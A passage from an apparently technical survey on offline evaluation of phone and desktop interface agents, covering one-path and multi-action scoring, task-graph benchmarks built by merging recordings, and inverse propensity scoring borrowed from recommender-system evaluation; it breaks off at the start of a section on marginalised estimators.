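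This explanation doesn't apply to the one-path score of 29.16%. To succeed under one-path scoring, an agent must take the default action at every step, so the script never has to return the agent from an alternative route. If the agent gave the same answers on a phone with the same screens, it would complete the task. Something else must explain the gap, such as differences between the recordings and the live app, an accepted answer that wouldn't have worked, or chance.

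The differences between these scores could well be due to chance. The group has only 16 tasks with three runs each, so the scores correspond to 14 successes out of 48 for one-path scoring, 23 for multi-action scoring, 7 for the live checker and about 8 for the judges. Runs of the same task also tend to end the same way, so the effective sample is smaller than 48. The difference between 14 and 8 could easily disappear with other tasks. The difference between 23 and 8 is harder to attribute to chance, and it has a plausible cause.

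Even so, the one-path result is a counterexample to the assumption that one-path success is a lower bound on true success. Rawles and colleagues make this assumption, as does *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025), which cites an agent whose success rate rose from 12% to 36% when tested online. In this group, however, one-path success was 12 percentage points higher than the success rate that people observed.

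Im and colleagues suggest keeping more than one reference path when annotators' routes differ greatly in length. This would reduce the bias towards short routes, but the agent would still not encounter the results of its own choice. *ElderBench* (2026) goes further by merging several recordings of a task into a graph, so an agent can follow a different recorded path to its end.

### AgentNetBench and its link to live results

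AgentNetBench applies the same idea to desktop computers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCUA*, built it from 100 tasks selected from their collection of 22,625 human demonstrations. Of these tasks, 61 are on Windows and 39 on macOS. They average 17.63 steps, about twice as many as MobiBench's. The researchers removed redundant actions from the recordings and added other plausible actions at each step by hand.

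A click must land in a box around one of the accepted targets, and a keyboard shortcut must match exactly. For typed text, the script counts the characters that must change to turn the agent's text into the recorded text. The agent must also declare the task finished at exactly the right step.

The published statistics for AgentNetBench don't make clear how many alternative actions its labels include. They list 2,143 actions for about 1,763 steps, or 1.2 per step if the total counts alternatives, but the counts by action type add up to only 1,271. If 1.2 is right, AgentNetBench's lists of accepted actions are much shorter than MobiBench's.

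The main score is the share of steps with an accepted answer, so an agent that makes one mistake can still get credit for the other steps in a task. Wang and colleagues report that this score strongly correlates with live success when agents have at most 15 steps. They chose a low limit because agents with more steps have more chances to recover from errors, and the offline score can't measure recovery. They describe the relation as a power law but give no coefficient in the text. Their results tables give offline scores for seven models. Five of these also have 15-step scores on OSWorld-Verified, a set of live desktop tasks.

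| Model | AgentNetBench, steps right | OSWorld-Verified, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |

The Pearson correlation for these five models is about 0.96, with one pair in the wrong order. Most of the correlation comes from the gap between the two weak general models and the three models trained to operate computers. A benchmark that only separated these two groups could produce a similar correlation.

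OpenCUA-7B beats OpenAI's agent by 2.1 points on AgentNetBench but trails it by 1.7 points in live tests. The order probably differs because Wang and colleagues trained the OpenCUA models on other demonstrations from the collection used for the benchmark. They note that this raises those models' offline scores relative to other models' scores. Alternative answers reduce the advantage of copying the annotators' habits but probably don't remove it.

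A power law is a reasonable shape for the relation, since independent steps would produce one with the number of steps as the exponent. A fit to the five models gives an exponent of about 13, so raising the step score from 75% to 76% would increase live success by roughly a fifth. Five points are too few to estimate the exponent precisely, but they suggest that small differences in the step score can correspond to large differences in live success.

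The correlation also doesn't show that the extra labels helped. Wang and colleagues don't report how the same models score when only the original action is accepted, and one-answer scores also correlated strongly with live success in the GUI-Libra results. Testing whether the labels help would require scoring the same agents both ways, preferably agents of similar ability.

Live tests are also imperfect. XLANG Lab, which published OSWorld-Verified, found that the original checkers could reject valid solutions their writers hadn't foreseen. In one task, the agent must join two data files, but the instructions don't specify what to do with the header rows, so the checker has to accept every sensible way of handling them. Listing all the valid results is usually easier than listing the valid actions on every screen, but people can still miss some.

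### Relabelling a Chinese benchmark

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecAgent*, found the same problem while preparing CMGUI-Bench, which has 390 recorded tasks and 2,574 steps in 44 Chinese apps. Many steps had more than one valid action, so they reviewed every step and labelled the alternatives. For example, a user can submit a search by tapping the search button or choosing a suggestion, and can reach some pages by tapping a tab or swiping sideways.

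Qwen3-VL-8B got 91.1% of steps right on CMGUI-Bench, compared with 46.4% on AndroidControl in the same paper. The extra labels can't be the whole reason for the gap, because the apps, language and instructions also differ, and Xie and colleagues drew the target boxes by hand. Their own 3-billion-parameter agent got 96.4% of steps and 80.0% of whole tasks right on CMGUI-Bench.

The way Xie and colleagues collected their data may have favored SecAgent. To save human effort, they had an auxiliary agent carry out many of the tasks, and people then checked and corrected its actions. The auxiliary agent and SecAgent both started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so if some of the benchmark's default paths came from the auxiliary agent, SecAgent may be more likely to follow them than its competitors are. The alternative labels give the other agents credit for different actions, but after each step those agents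 still have to continue from a screen on the default path.

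## Merging recordings into a task graph: ElderBench and SMAN-Bench

An evaluator can let an agent continue from its own choice by recording a task several times and joining the recordings wherever they pass through the same screen. This produces a *task graph*, whose nodes are screens and whose edges are actions that lead from one screen to another. If one annotator found the printer paper by searching and another found it in the order history, an agent can take either route and see the screens that follow.

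A task graph treats several states as equivalent, whereas MobiBench treats several actions on one screen as equivalent. Each node in the graph is a set of equivalent states, and an agent at that node may take any action that an annotator took in any of them. This gives the agent more choices without extra recordings, but every merge assumes that the software would respond to an action the same way in each merged state.

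### Building a graph from demonstrations

*ElderBench* tests phone agents on 249 requests collected from older people in China. It uses task graphs for 119 of them, in five apps for payment, messaging, maps, shopping and travel, where live tests would involve private accounts or unstable content. It builds the graphs in four steps.

1. Annotators carry out each task on a real phone in several valid ways. At each step they save the screenshot, the list of interface elements and the action.
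2. A matching procedure compares screens from different recordings. It uses a signature of the page, its anchor text (wording that identifies the page), the package name (Android's identifier for the app) and features of the elements.
3. Matching screens become one node, and the recorded actions become edges between nodes.
4. The screens on which the task is complete become end nodes.

During a test, each of the agent's actions must match an edge leaving the current node. Typed text only has to match approximately, and a tap may be up to 50 pixels off. To pass, the agent must reach an end node and declare the task finished.

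On a screen 2,400 pixels tall, 50 pixels is about 2% of the height, so this rule is much less likely than the 14% rule in Android in the Wild to accept a tap on the button below. It could also be too strict. If the tolerance is measured from the annotator's tap and not from the edge of the button, an agent that taps the other end of a wide "Pay" button will fail.

### Building the graph before the tasks

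*SMAN-Bench* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) worked in the opposite order. It started from Mobile3M, a collection of about 3.1 million pages that a program had gathered by exploring 49 apps. Language models then selected paths through these pages, inferred the purpose of each action and wrote instructions to fit. This produced 12,854 instructions from 800 templates. The templates have slots for details such as a laptop's memory and colour. An agent earns partial credit on the pages where it gets these details right, and completes the task by reaching a suitable final page.

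The main merging rule comes from *MobileVLM* (2024), which introduced Mobile3M. The exploration program compared each new page with the five most similar pages it already had. It treated two pages as the same if fewer than five elements differed and the screenshots differed by less than 30%, which left 998,334 distinct pages. Xu and colleagues also merge pages whose buttons hold the same values, so results of the same search in two browsers can share a node.

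These thresholds suit a program designed to avoid exploring the same page twice, but they are loose for a benchmark. When an agent adds paper to the basket, the only visible change may be a counter going from 0 to 1. Only one element and a few pixels differ, so the rule would treat the pages before and after as the same.

*ColorBench* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule that covers this case. A model first describes each screenshot in words, to find pairs that might match. A vision-language model then judges whether it would take an action, such as "Add to Cart", to turn one screen in the pair into the other. If so, the screens stay separate. People check the result. The finished graph has 1,989 screenshots and supports 175 tasks, whose shortest solutions average about 13 steps.

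### When the agent leaves the graph

No graph has an edge for every action an agent might try. ElderBench counts an action without a matching edge as invalid, but doesn't specify whether the run then ends or the agent may try again. If the run continues, an agent with 25 steps could recover from several invalid actions.

*MobiFlow* (2026) merges recordings into graphs for 240 tasks in 20 apps. After a wrong action, it leaves the screen unchanged, shows a blank screen or shows a prompt written for the task. When the screen stays unchanged, a mistake only uses up a step. An agent that taps "Subscribe" would see the same product page and could then tap "Add to basket" and pass, although on a real phone it would already have started monthly deliveries.

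SMAN-Bench includes more wrong turns, because the program that collected its pages did not follow a particular task. An agent can explore them until it reaches a limit of 20 or 25 steps. Searches are more restricted, because each instruction has a fixed pool of queries and any other query is invalid, even a sensible one.

To include some mistakes in the graph, Song and colleagues ran models on the tasks, noted where the models went wrong and added the screens that followed. An agent that makes the same mistakes can therefore notice them and go back, but the graph is less likely to include the screens that follow other mistakes, so it may favor the models used to build it.

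### Graph scores and live results

ElderBench also has live results, but they cover the other 130 tasks, in 15 different apps. The table shows the five agents with the highest overall scores.

| Agent | Live tasks completed | Graph tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 76.2% | 16.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 68.5% | 20.2% |
| AutoGLM | 51.5% | 20.2% |
| UI-Venus-1.5 | 50.8% | 31.1% |

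Of these five agents, the best in live apps scored lowest on the graphs, and the worst in live apps scored highest. Across all nine agents, the two scores correlate at only about 0.47. ElderBench attributes the low graph scores partly to the matching rule, which gives agents less room to recover than a live app does, but warns that the two sets of tasks are not a controlled comparison. Payment and travel tasks may be harder. The live scores also come from a model judge, Qwen3-VL-Flash, which is from the same family as the top agent. People agreed with its verdicts on 93% of AutoGLM's runs, but the published check covers only that agent.

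Xu and colleagues compared graph scoring with one-path scoring on SMAN-Bench. They tested 15 combinations of a model and an agent framework on simple and complex tasks separately, which gave 30 comparisons. Graph scoring produced a higher success rate in 21 of these, a lower one in seven and the same one in two. The largest gain was 12 percentage points and the largest drop was 7.9.

The gains are expected, since the graph accepts more routes. The drops are harder to explain, because an agent that gives every reference answer should also reach the end of a graph that contains the reference path. But its answers may change when it sees its own history instead of the recorded one. Xu and colleagues observe that agents in the graph tend to get trapped after an early mistake. Neither score measures how often the same agents would finish these tasks in live apps.

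Song and colleagues ran some of their tasks on real phones and list ten that failed both there and on the graph, with the reason for each failure. In about six, the reasons are similar. For example, the agent couldn't find the option to share a shop's page. In one of the others, the agent tapped an advertisement on the phone but failed at a search on the graph. A list of failures can show that the graph reproduces some real difficulties, but not that success rates on the graph match those on phones. MobiFlow claims to agree more closely with human assessment than AndroidWorld does, but its results tables contain no human scores.

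### Paths that nobody recorded

Merging can create paths that no annotator performed. Suppose the task is to order a box of printer paper for delivery to the office, and the shop's saved address is the customer's home. On the product page, "Buy now" uses the current address and "Send to office" uses the office address. Two annotators each complete the task in four steps:

- The first changes the current address to the office, opens the paper's product page, taps "Buy now" and places the order.
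- The second searches for the paper, opens its product page, taps "Send to office" and places the order.

If the product page looks the same in both recordings and doesn't show the address, the benchmark merges the two copies. An agent can then combine either beginning with either ending, which gives four paths.

| First two actions | Last two actions | Recorded | Graph's verdict | Where the paper goes |
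|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change address, open product page | "Buy now", place order | Yes | Success | Office |
| Search, open product page | "Send to office", place order | Yes | Success | Office |
| Change address, open product page | "Send to office", place order | No | Success | Office |
| Search, open product page | "Buy now", place order | No | Success | Home |

The last two are *spliced paths*, made of parts from different recordings. The first would work in the live shop, since choosing the office twice does no harm. The second would fail there, because "Buy now" worked only after the first annotator had changed the address. The agent also can't see this mistake in the graph, because "Buy now" leads to the first annotator's checkout page, which shows the office address. In the live shop, a careful agent would see the home address and could correct it.

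The share of unrecorded paths grows quickly with the number of recordings. According to MobiFlow, for example, seven recordings cover every valid path for commenting on the social network Weibo, a task of about 15 steps. Seven recordings that share only one middle screen can produce 49 paths, 42 of them spliced from two recordings. With two shared screens, the total can reach 343.

A benchmark can avoid some false paths by leaving risky screens unmerged. *TRACE* (2026), which builds graphs from the runs of web-search agents, keeps each run's search results separate so that they can't link unrelated web pages. But with too little merging, the benchmark again rejects good actions. If a changed advertisement keeps two copies of the product page apart, the graph loses the real spliced path along with the false one. ElderBench doesn't report how often its matching procedure merges screens it should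 keep apart or keeps apart screens it should merge.

### When it is safe to merge two states

An evaluator can safely merge two states if every sequence of later actions would lead to the same screens and the same final result from both. A step-by-step version of this condition requires each action to have the same immediate result in both states and to lead to two states that are themselves safe to merge. Computer scientists call this step-by-step relation a *bisimulation*. The two versions are equivalent if the app is deterministic.

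The two product pages fail this test because "Buy now" leads to different delivery addresses. The condition has to include the final result because both orders might end on the same "Thank you" screen.

In practice, the evaluator can ignore differences that don't affect the task, such as the phone's battery level. If the task were only to find the price of the paper, the delivery address wouldn't matter either. A graph built for one task, as in ElderBench, therefore has to meet a weaker condition than ColorBench's single graph, where each merge has to be safe for all 175 tasks.

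A screenshot can't establish that a merge is safe, because it shows only the current screen and the condition covers everything that could happen afterwards. A product page may look the same whether the basket is empty or full, or after the user's login has expired. The list of interface elements adds detail but has the same limit. So does ColorBench's stricter check, in which the model compares two images. A human checker who knows the app may still spot a hidden difference.

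Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Bisimulation for GUI Agent Memory*, tested how much the merging rule matters. They were building a memory for web agents rather than a benchmark, but that also requires deciding which pages count as the same. Two tabs may look almost identical while the same click has a different effect on each. The paper's rule merges two states only if the agent got roughly the same result when it tried the same action in both.

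On ten small web tasks, an agent without a memory succeeded in 72.3% of 400 test runs. Adding a memory that merged pages by appearance changed this to 70.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, while merging them by behaviour raised it to 78.2%. The whole gain came from tasks with interchangeable parts, such as tabs and menus. The appearance rule merged fewer states than the behaviour rule, so its problem was merging the wrong ones, not merging too many. The experiment used one model and one random seed.

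Zhang and colleagues merge two states only if the agent has tried at least one of the same actions in both. A benchmark would have difficulty using this rule. The two annotators did different things on the product page, so the rule would keep their recordings apart and the graph would gain no new paths. A merge is useful to a benchmark because it carries an action over to a state where nobody tried it, so the recordings contain no direct evidence of what the action does there. Someone would have to perform each spliced path in the real app to find out whether it works, which means two extra runs for the printer paper and 42 for seven recordings that share one screen.

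## Correcting for unseen choices: inverse propensity scoring in recommender evaluation

Developers of *recommender systems*, the programs that choose which products, films or songs an online shop or streaming service shows each user, also have to judge choices that nobody tried. Before replacing a system, they want to know how well the new version would do, but their records contain outcomes only for what the old version showed. The usual statistical correction gives extra weight to recorded outcomes that had little chance of appearing. It works well under certain conditions, but one-path benchmarks for interface agents meet very few of them. The formulas still help explain these benchmarks, because the match score is a special case of one of them.

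### Unseen is not the same as disliked

Suppose a shop has room for one offer on its home page. The old system chooses at random, showing standard paper to 80% of visitors and recycled paper to 20%. Out of 100 visitors, 20 of the 80 who see standard paper buy it, and 10 of the 20 who see recycled paper buy it. A new system would reverse the proportions. If the buying rates stay at 25% and 50%, the new system would sell paper to 45% of visitors, compared with 30% under the old one.

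A developer who counts every unseen offer as a refusal gets the opposite ranking. Each recorded sale is then weighted by the system's probability of making that offer. The old system scores (20 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2) / 100 = 18% and the new one scores (20 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8) / 100 = 12%. The old system scores higher because the records mostly contain the offer it makes most often.

Statisticians call outcomes *missing not at random* when the chance that an outcome is recorded depends on its value. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two common causes. Users choose what to rate and tend to rate things they like, and the system chooses what users see. The survey also warns of a feedback loop in which the next system learns from data that the last one helped to produce.

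Clicks are especially hard to interpret. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a user clicks on an item only after seeing it and finding it relevant, so the probability of a click is the probability of seeing the item times the probability that it is relevant. If an item is relevant to 60% of users but only 10% see it, 6% click. A click is evidence of interest, but a missing click may mean that the user disliked the item or never saw it. Yang and colleagues' partially verifiable reward has the same ambiguity, because a 1 is reliable but a 0 is not.

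### Three estimators on one example

The old system is the *logging policy*, because it produced the stored data, and the new one is the *target policy*. *Off-policy evaluation* uses the logging policy's data to estimate how well the target policy would do. The *propensity* of a recorded choice is the probability with which the logging policy made it. The *importance weight* is the target policy's probability of making that choice divided by the propensity.

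The *inverse propensity scoring* estimator, or IPS, multiplies each recorded reward by its importance weight and takes the average:

IPS estimate = (1/n) · Σ [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] · r

Here n is the number of records, x is the situation, a is the recorded choice, r is its reward, π is the target policy and μ is the logging policy. In the shop, a sale has a reward of 1. The weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for standard paper and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for recycled paper. The estimate is (20 × 0.25 + 10 × 4) / 100 = 45%, which is correct.

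The estimator is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average over many possible sets of records. A choice appears in the records with probability μ and is then weighted by π/μ, so it contributes an average weight of μ × π/μ = π, the probability that the target policy would make it. For one visitor, standard paper contributes 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.05 on average and recycled paper contributes 0.2 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.40, for a total of 45%.

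Any single set of records can still be misleading. Suppose 24 visitors see the recycled paper instead of 20, and the buying rates stay the same. The 12 sales of recycled paper and 19 sales of standard paper now give an estimate of 52.75%. The weights should average 1, but here they add up to 115 for 100 visitors. The *self-normalised* estimator, or SNIPS, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which gives 52.75 / 115 = 45.9%. It usually varies less than IPS but has a small bias.

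The *doubly robust estimator* starts from a prediction and corrects it with the records. Suppose a model predicts that 30% of visitors would buy standard paper and 40% would buy recycled paper. The prediction for the new system is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 40% = 38%. For the original records, the model predicts 24 sales of standard paper and 8 of recycled paper, but the shop made 20 and 10. The weighted correction is (0.25 × −4 + 4 × 2) / 100 = 7 percentage points, so the estimate is 45%.

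| Estimator | 20 visitors saw recycled paper | 24 visitors saw recycled paper |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction alone | 38% | 38% |
| IPS | 45% | 52.8% |
| SNIPS | 45% | 45.9% |
| Doubly robust | 45% | 46.7% |
| True value | 45% | 45% |

The estimator is called "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either the propensities or the model is correct. Correct propensities let the correction remove the model's error on average, and if the model is correct, its errors average zero regardless of the weights.

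The shop's records meet four conditions that these estimators need:

- The developer knows the propensities or can estimate them well.
- The logging policy sometimes makes every choice that the target policy might make. This condition is called *support*.
- The reward follows from a single choice, and that choice doesn't change what happens at the next one.
- Nothing outside the records influences both the choice and the reward.

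The last condition rules out hidden common causes. If staff had shown the recycled paper mainly to customers who phoned to ask for it, its 50% buying rate would partly reflect those requests, and weighting would carry that error into the estimate for the new system. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) lists this condition and support among the standard assumptions for one-step problems.

### Testing the correction on film ratings

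*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied this kind of weighting to evaluating predicted ratings. The title compares recommendations to medical treatments, which doctors may give mainly to the patients they expect to benefit. For ratings, the propensity is the probability that a user's rating of an item is recorded. Every user-item pair should count equally, so each recorded rating is weighted by 1 divided by that probability.

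Testing the method requires knowing the missing ratings, so Schnabel and colleagues made a partly artificial dataset. They began with about 100,000 real ratings of 1,683 films by 944 users and used a model to fill in the rest. They then hid about 95% of the completed table. Ratings of four or five stars had the highest chance of remaining visible. Each star below four divided that chance by four, so a one-star rating was 1/64 as likely to remain visible as a five-star one.

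They invented five sets of predictions with known faults and estimated the average error of each from 50 random samples of visible ratings. The table shows three of them, with errors measured in stars. The naive estimate is the plain average over visible ratings.

| Fault in the predictions | True error | IPS | SNIPS | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some one-star films get five stars | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.011 |
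| The same number of four-star films get five stars | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.173 |
| Ratings are one star too low, and one-star films get five | 2.579 | 2.581 | 2.579 | 1.168 |

The first fault is four times as serious as the second, but the naive estimate makes it look about 16 times smaller. Visible ratings include few one-star films, so they contain few of the worst mistakes. Both weighted estimates rank the faults correctly.

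This experiment favours weighting because the researchers set the propensities themselves and gave the estimators the exact values. When they instead estimated the propensities from small random samples of ratings, the weighted estimates were never worse than the naive one.

"Recommendations as Treatments" tests the method on real data by training recommenders on ratings that users chose to give and checking them on ratings of randomly chosen items. The Yahoo! R3 dataset has more than 300,000 song ratings by 15,400 users, 5,400 of whom also rated ten random songs. For the Coat dataset, 290 paid workers browsed an online shop with 300 coats, then each rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. Inverse propensity weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989 on the songs and from 1.202 to 1.093 on the coats. These results show that weighting can improve training, but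 they don't directly measure how well it estimates the quality of an existing recommender.

### When developers have to estimate the propensities

Wrong propensities can reverse a comparison. If the shop's developer believed that 40% of visitors were due to see the recycled paper, the weights would be 0.2/0.6 = 0.33 and 0.8/0.4 = 2. IPS would then give the new system 26.7%, less than the old system's 30%. Schnabel and colleagues derive the general rule for ratings, under which a rating counts half as much as it should if its estimated propensity is twice the true one.

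The song result depended on good propensities. Schnabel and colleagues had estimated them using 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700 in all. In *Offline Recommender Learning Meets Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Saito (2019) repeated the test without those random ratings, using four methods that need only the self-selected ones. The mean squared error rose from 1.017 to between 1.732 and 1.868, while training without weights gave 1.831. Most of the benefit therefore came from the small random sample. On the coats, where the self-selected ratings were closer to the random ones, the error rose only from 1.112 to about 1.22.

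Khatami, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation*, used the coat data to test evaluation itself. They trained one model to predict which coats people would like and scored it on different sets of ratings. Its recall, the share of liked coats it found, was 0.698 on self-selected ratings but only 0.221 on random ones. Weighting by propensity gave 0.202, close to the random result. Weighting did less to correct AUC, which measures how well the model ranks liked coats above disliked ones. AUC was 0.751 on the self-selected ratings, 0.760 with weighting, and 0.791 on the random ratings, so weighting closed less than a quarter of the gap.

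A record can lack the reward even for a choice the system did make. A customer may never scroll down to the fifth product in a list, so the shop can't learn whether it appealed. Takahashi, Maru and Shoji (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards*, show that ordinary estimates are then too low, even when the propensities for the system's choices are exact. They correct for this by also dividing by the probability that the reward was visible. In simulations with the strongest position effect, this reduced the mean squared error by about 88.4%. The best version used a rough visibility rate for each position. Using the true probabilities removed the bias but made the estimates vary much more.

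Evidence from live services is less encouraging. In *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*, Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023) ran five models on each of five commercial services, including a pet store and a video service, to check whether the best model offline also had the highest click rate online. The standard offline measure picked the right model in 12.86% of comparisons, below the 20% expected from choosing at random. This rose to 34.29% when they followed the order of events and reduced the credit for popular items, which is a crude substitute for using propensities.

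Those percentages match 9 and 24 successes out of 70 comparisons, one for each of 14 list lengths on five services. The 14 comparisons within a service are far from independent because they use the same five models. The researchers also chose the best setting after seeing the live results. A partial correction probably helps, but it still picked the wrong model about two times out of three.

### Choices that the old system never makes

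Weighting can't recover an outcome that had no chance of appearing. If the old shop had never shown recycled paper, its propensity would be zero and its importance weight undefined. But no record would include recycled paper, so the computer would never calculate that weight and would report an estimate without any warning.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) work out the size of the resulting error in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*. IPS effectively gives every unsupported choice a reward of zero, so its estimate leaves out the expected reward from those choices, and more data doesn't correct this.

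IPS in effect gives unsupported choices a reward of zero, which can be harsh or generous depending on the reward scale. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example in which rewards run from −1 to 0, so zero is the best possible result. A good policy has a true value of −0.1 and a bad one has −0.7. If 60% of the bad policy's choices are unsupported and each has a reward of −1, IPS leaves out their contribution of −0.6 and estimates the bad policy's value at −0.1, the same as the good policy's.

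They consider three remedies for unsupported choices: forbidding them, predicting their rewards with a model, or accepting only target policies that rarely make them. The last resembles the penalty in the GUI-Libra experiments, which kept agents close to a model that imitated the annotators. Predicting rewards leads back to the doubly robust estimator, but without its usual protection. Tamano points out that the estimator's bias then depends on the reward model's errors on unsupported choices, which the records contain no data to correct.

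Support fails almost completely when the old system always makes the same choice in the same situation. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three items, which can be ranked in six ways. The old system always uses one ranking, so the weights for the other five are undefined. If the new system uses that ranking 10% of the time, IPS leaves out all the reward from the other 90%.

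Tanaka and colleagues avoid this by using the randomness of people's clicks. A user may still click on the item in third place, even if the old system always puts it there. In their example, users click on that item with probability 0.2 under the old system and 0.48 under the new one, so a recorded click gets a weight of 0.48/0.2 = 2.4. This works if every relevant item has some chance of a click and if an item's value after the click doesn't depend on the rest of the list. In a test with data from a video app, the method was still noticeably biased when both systems were fully predictable, because some items had no chance of a click under the old ranking.

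### The match score as a propensity estimate

A one-path benchmark can be written as a log of this kind. The recorded screen and history are the situation, and the reference action is the choice. The benchmark treats every reference action as correct, so every reward is 1. It has only one action per screen and no record of how likely the annotator was to choose it, so the obvious substitute is a propensity of 1. The IPS formula then becomes:

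(1/n) · Σ [π(reference action | screen) / 1] · 1 = M

For a deterministic agent, this equals the match score, because each term is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (2017) uses the same formula, with varying rewards, to train translation systems and calls it "deterministic propensity matching".

Sachdeva and colleagues' result gives the error of the match score. The match score counts every unrecorded action as zero, which is correct for "Subscribe" but wrong for "Buy again". If the reference actions are all valid, the score is too low by exactly η, the unseen valid mass in the GUI-Libra bound.

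The zero for unrecorded actions comes from the choice of scale, not from the recordings. Suppose the benchmark records failures instead, with 0 for a correct action and 1 for a wrong one. Every recorded value is then 0, so the same formula gives every agent an estimated failure rate of 0%, even one with a match score of 40%. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) warns more generally that adding a constant to every loss can change which system looks best under plain IPS.

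SNIPS doesn't have this problem with scale, but it is no more useful here. When every reward is 1, the top and bottom of the fraction are the same:

Σ π(reference action | screen) / Σ π(reference action | screen) = 100%

An agent that matches one step in 1,000 gets the same 100% as one that matches all of them, while an agent that never matches gets 0/0, which is undefined. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, prove more generally that SNIPS reaches its maximum as soon as a system gives some probability to one of the best recorded outputs and none to the worse ones. A log of successes contains no worse outputs, so the second condition is always met. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a related failure in a recommender, where the SNIPS estimate can rise as the new policy moves away from the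 recorded choices.

Other remedies also give 100% on these recordings. If the evaluator forbids unsupported actions, every agent has to take the one recorded action on each screen. A reward model trained only on these successful recordings may predict success for every action, including "Subscribe". The doubly robust estimate is then also 100%, since the predictions for the recorded actions have no errors to correct.

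Data from a logging policy that always makes the same choice can still be useful. Lawrence and colleagues describe translation experiments in which the old system produced one translation per sentence, but the quality scores varied, so a reward model could learn what made some translations better than others. On a test set of talks, training with this model raised the BLEU score, a measure of similarity to human translations, by up to 2.02 points from 22.76. Self-normalised training without the model raised it by 0.67 points. The experiments measured learning, not evaluation, but they show how much it helps to have poor outcomes in the log.

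### What a benchmark would have to record

Weighting could help if the people or program recording the data sometimes took different actions on the same screen. Suppose a collection program chooses "Add to basket" with probability 0.5, "Buy again" with probability 0.3 and "Subscribe" with probability 0.2. It records 100 visits to the product page, split in those proportions, and assigns a reward of 1 to the first two actions and 0 to "Subscribe". An agent that always taps "Buy again" matches 30 visits, each weighted by 1/0.3, so its IPS estimate is 100%, while the estimate for an agent that always taps "Subscribe" is 0%.

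The benchmark also has to keep the failures. If its developers delete the 20 visits with "Subscribe", an agent that always taps "Add to basket" matches 50 of the remaining 80, each with a weight of 2, and inverse propensity scoring gives it an impossible 125%. With SNIPS, the error is less obvious. An agent that chooses between "Add to basket" and "Subscribe" with equal probability gets the correct 50% with the full log but 100% after the deletion.

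The program should save its probabilities when it makes each choice, because they are hard to reconstruct later. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) describes an advertising log that includes them and ways to check the recorded values for errors. For example, the importance weights should average about 1 if the log has full support. The paper also warns that estimates vary more as the propensities get smaller. If the program taps "Buy again" only 1% of the time, 1,000 visits contain about ten of those taps, and each has a weight of 100 in the estimate for an agent that always taps it.

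Existing human recordings might provide some of this variety. The largest portion of Android in the Wild has about 2,000 recordings per instruction, so the share of annotators who took each action could serve as an estimated propensity. An evaluator would first have to decide which screens count as the same, which carries the same risks as building a task graph. Annotators may also know things the recording doesn't show. One might tap "Buy again" because they remember that the last order was the right paper, and an agent without that knowledge could buy the wrong one. Routes that no annotator took would still have no support.

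The reward also has to measure what the user cares about. If the log records a reward of 1 for "Subscribe" because one box is in the basket, IPS will reproduce that mistake even with correct propensities. Even a good reward for one tap doesn't show whether the agent would finish the task, because each tap changes the next screen. To estimate the result of a whole run, IPS multiplies the weights from all its steps, which makes the estimates vary far more.

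Collecting such a log requires live software, because the program has to carry out actions that a careful annotator would avoid. In the example, one visit in five starts monthly deliveries, so the developers would need a test account or a copy of the shop. They would need it only while recording, and could then use the same log to evaluate any number of agents whose actions it supports.

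## Weighting groups of actions instead of single actions

Inverse propensity scoring becomes unreliable when there are many possible actions, because most of them have small propensities and can get very large weights. Online shops have this problem because their catalogues contain thousands or millions of products, and interface agents have it because a phone screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels has about 2.6 million points to tap. Recommender researchers deal with it by weighting groups of similar actions, or features such as a film's genre, instead of single actions. This makes the weights much smaller, but the estimate is only reliable if the actions in a group have the same result.

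### Three ways to submit a search

Suppose people who type "printer paper" into the shop's search field usually tap the search button, sometimes tap a suggestion, and rarely press Enter. A new agent nearly always presses Enter.

| Action | People | New agent | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search button | 90% | 8% | 0.09 |
| Suggestion | 8% | 2% | 0.25 |
| Enter | 2% | 90% | 45 |
| Any of the three | 100% | 100% | 1 |

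Suppose also that the log holds 1,000 searches, and that the right paper appears in the results 70% of the time, however people submit the search. Only about 20 records contain Enter, and each successful one adds 4.5 percentage points to the agent's IPS estimate. The estimate is right on average, but its standard error is about 17 points. If the evaluator treats the three actions as one group, every record has a weight of 1, so the estimate is the success rate in the log, with a standard error of 1.4 points. IPS would need about 130 times as many records to be as precise.

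Grouping also helps when the agent takes actions that are missing from the log. If nobody in the log had pressed Enter, IPS would leave out 90% of the agent's searches, but the group's weight would still be 1.

### The marginalised estimator

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, developed this idea into *marginalised inverse propensity scoring*, or MIPS. For groups, the formula is:

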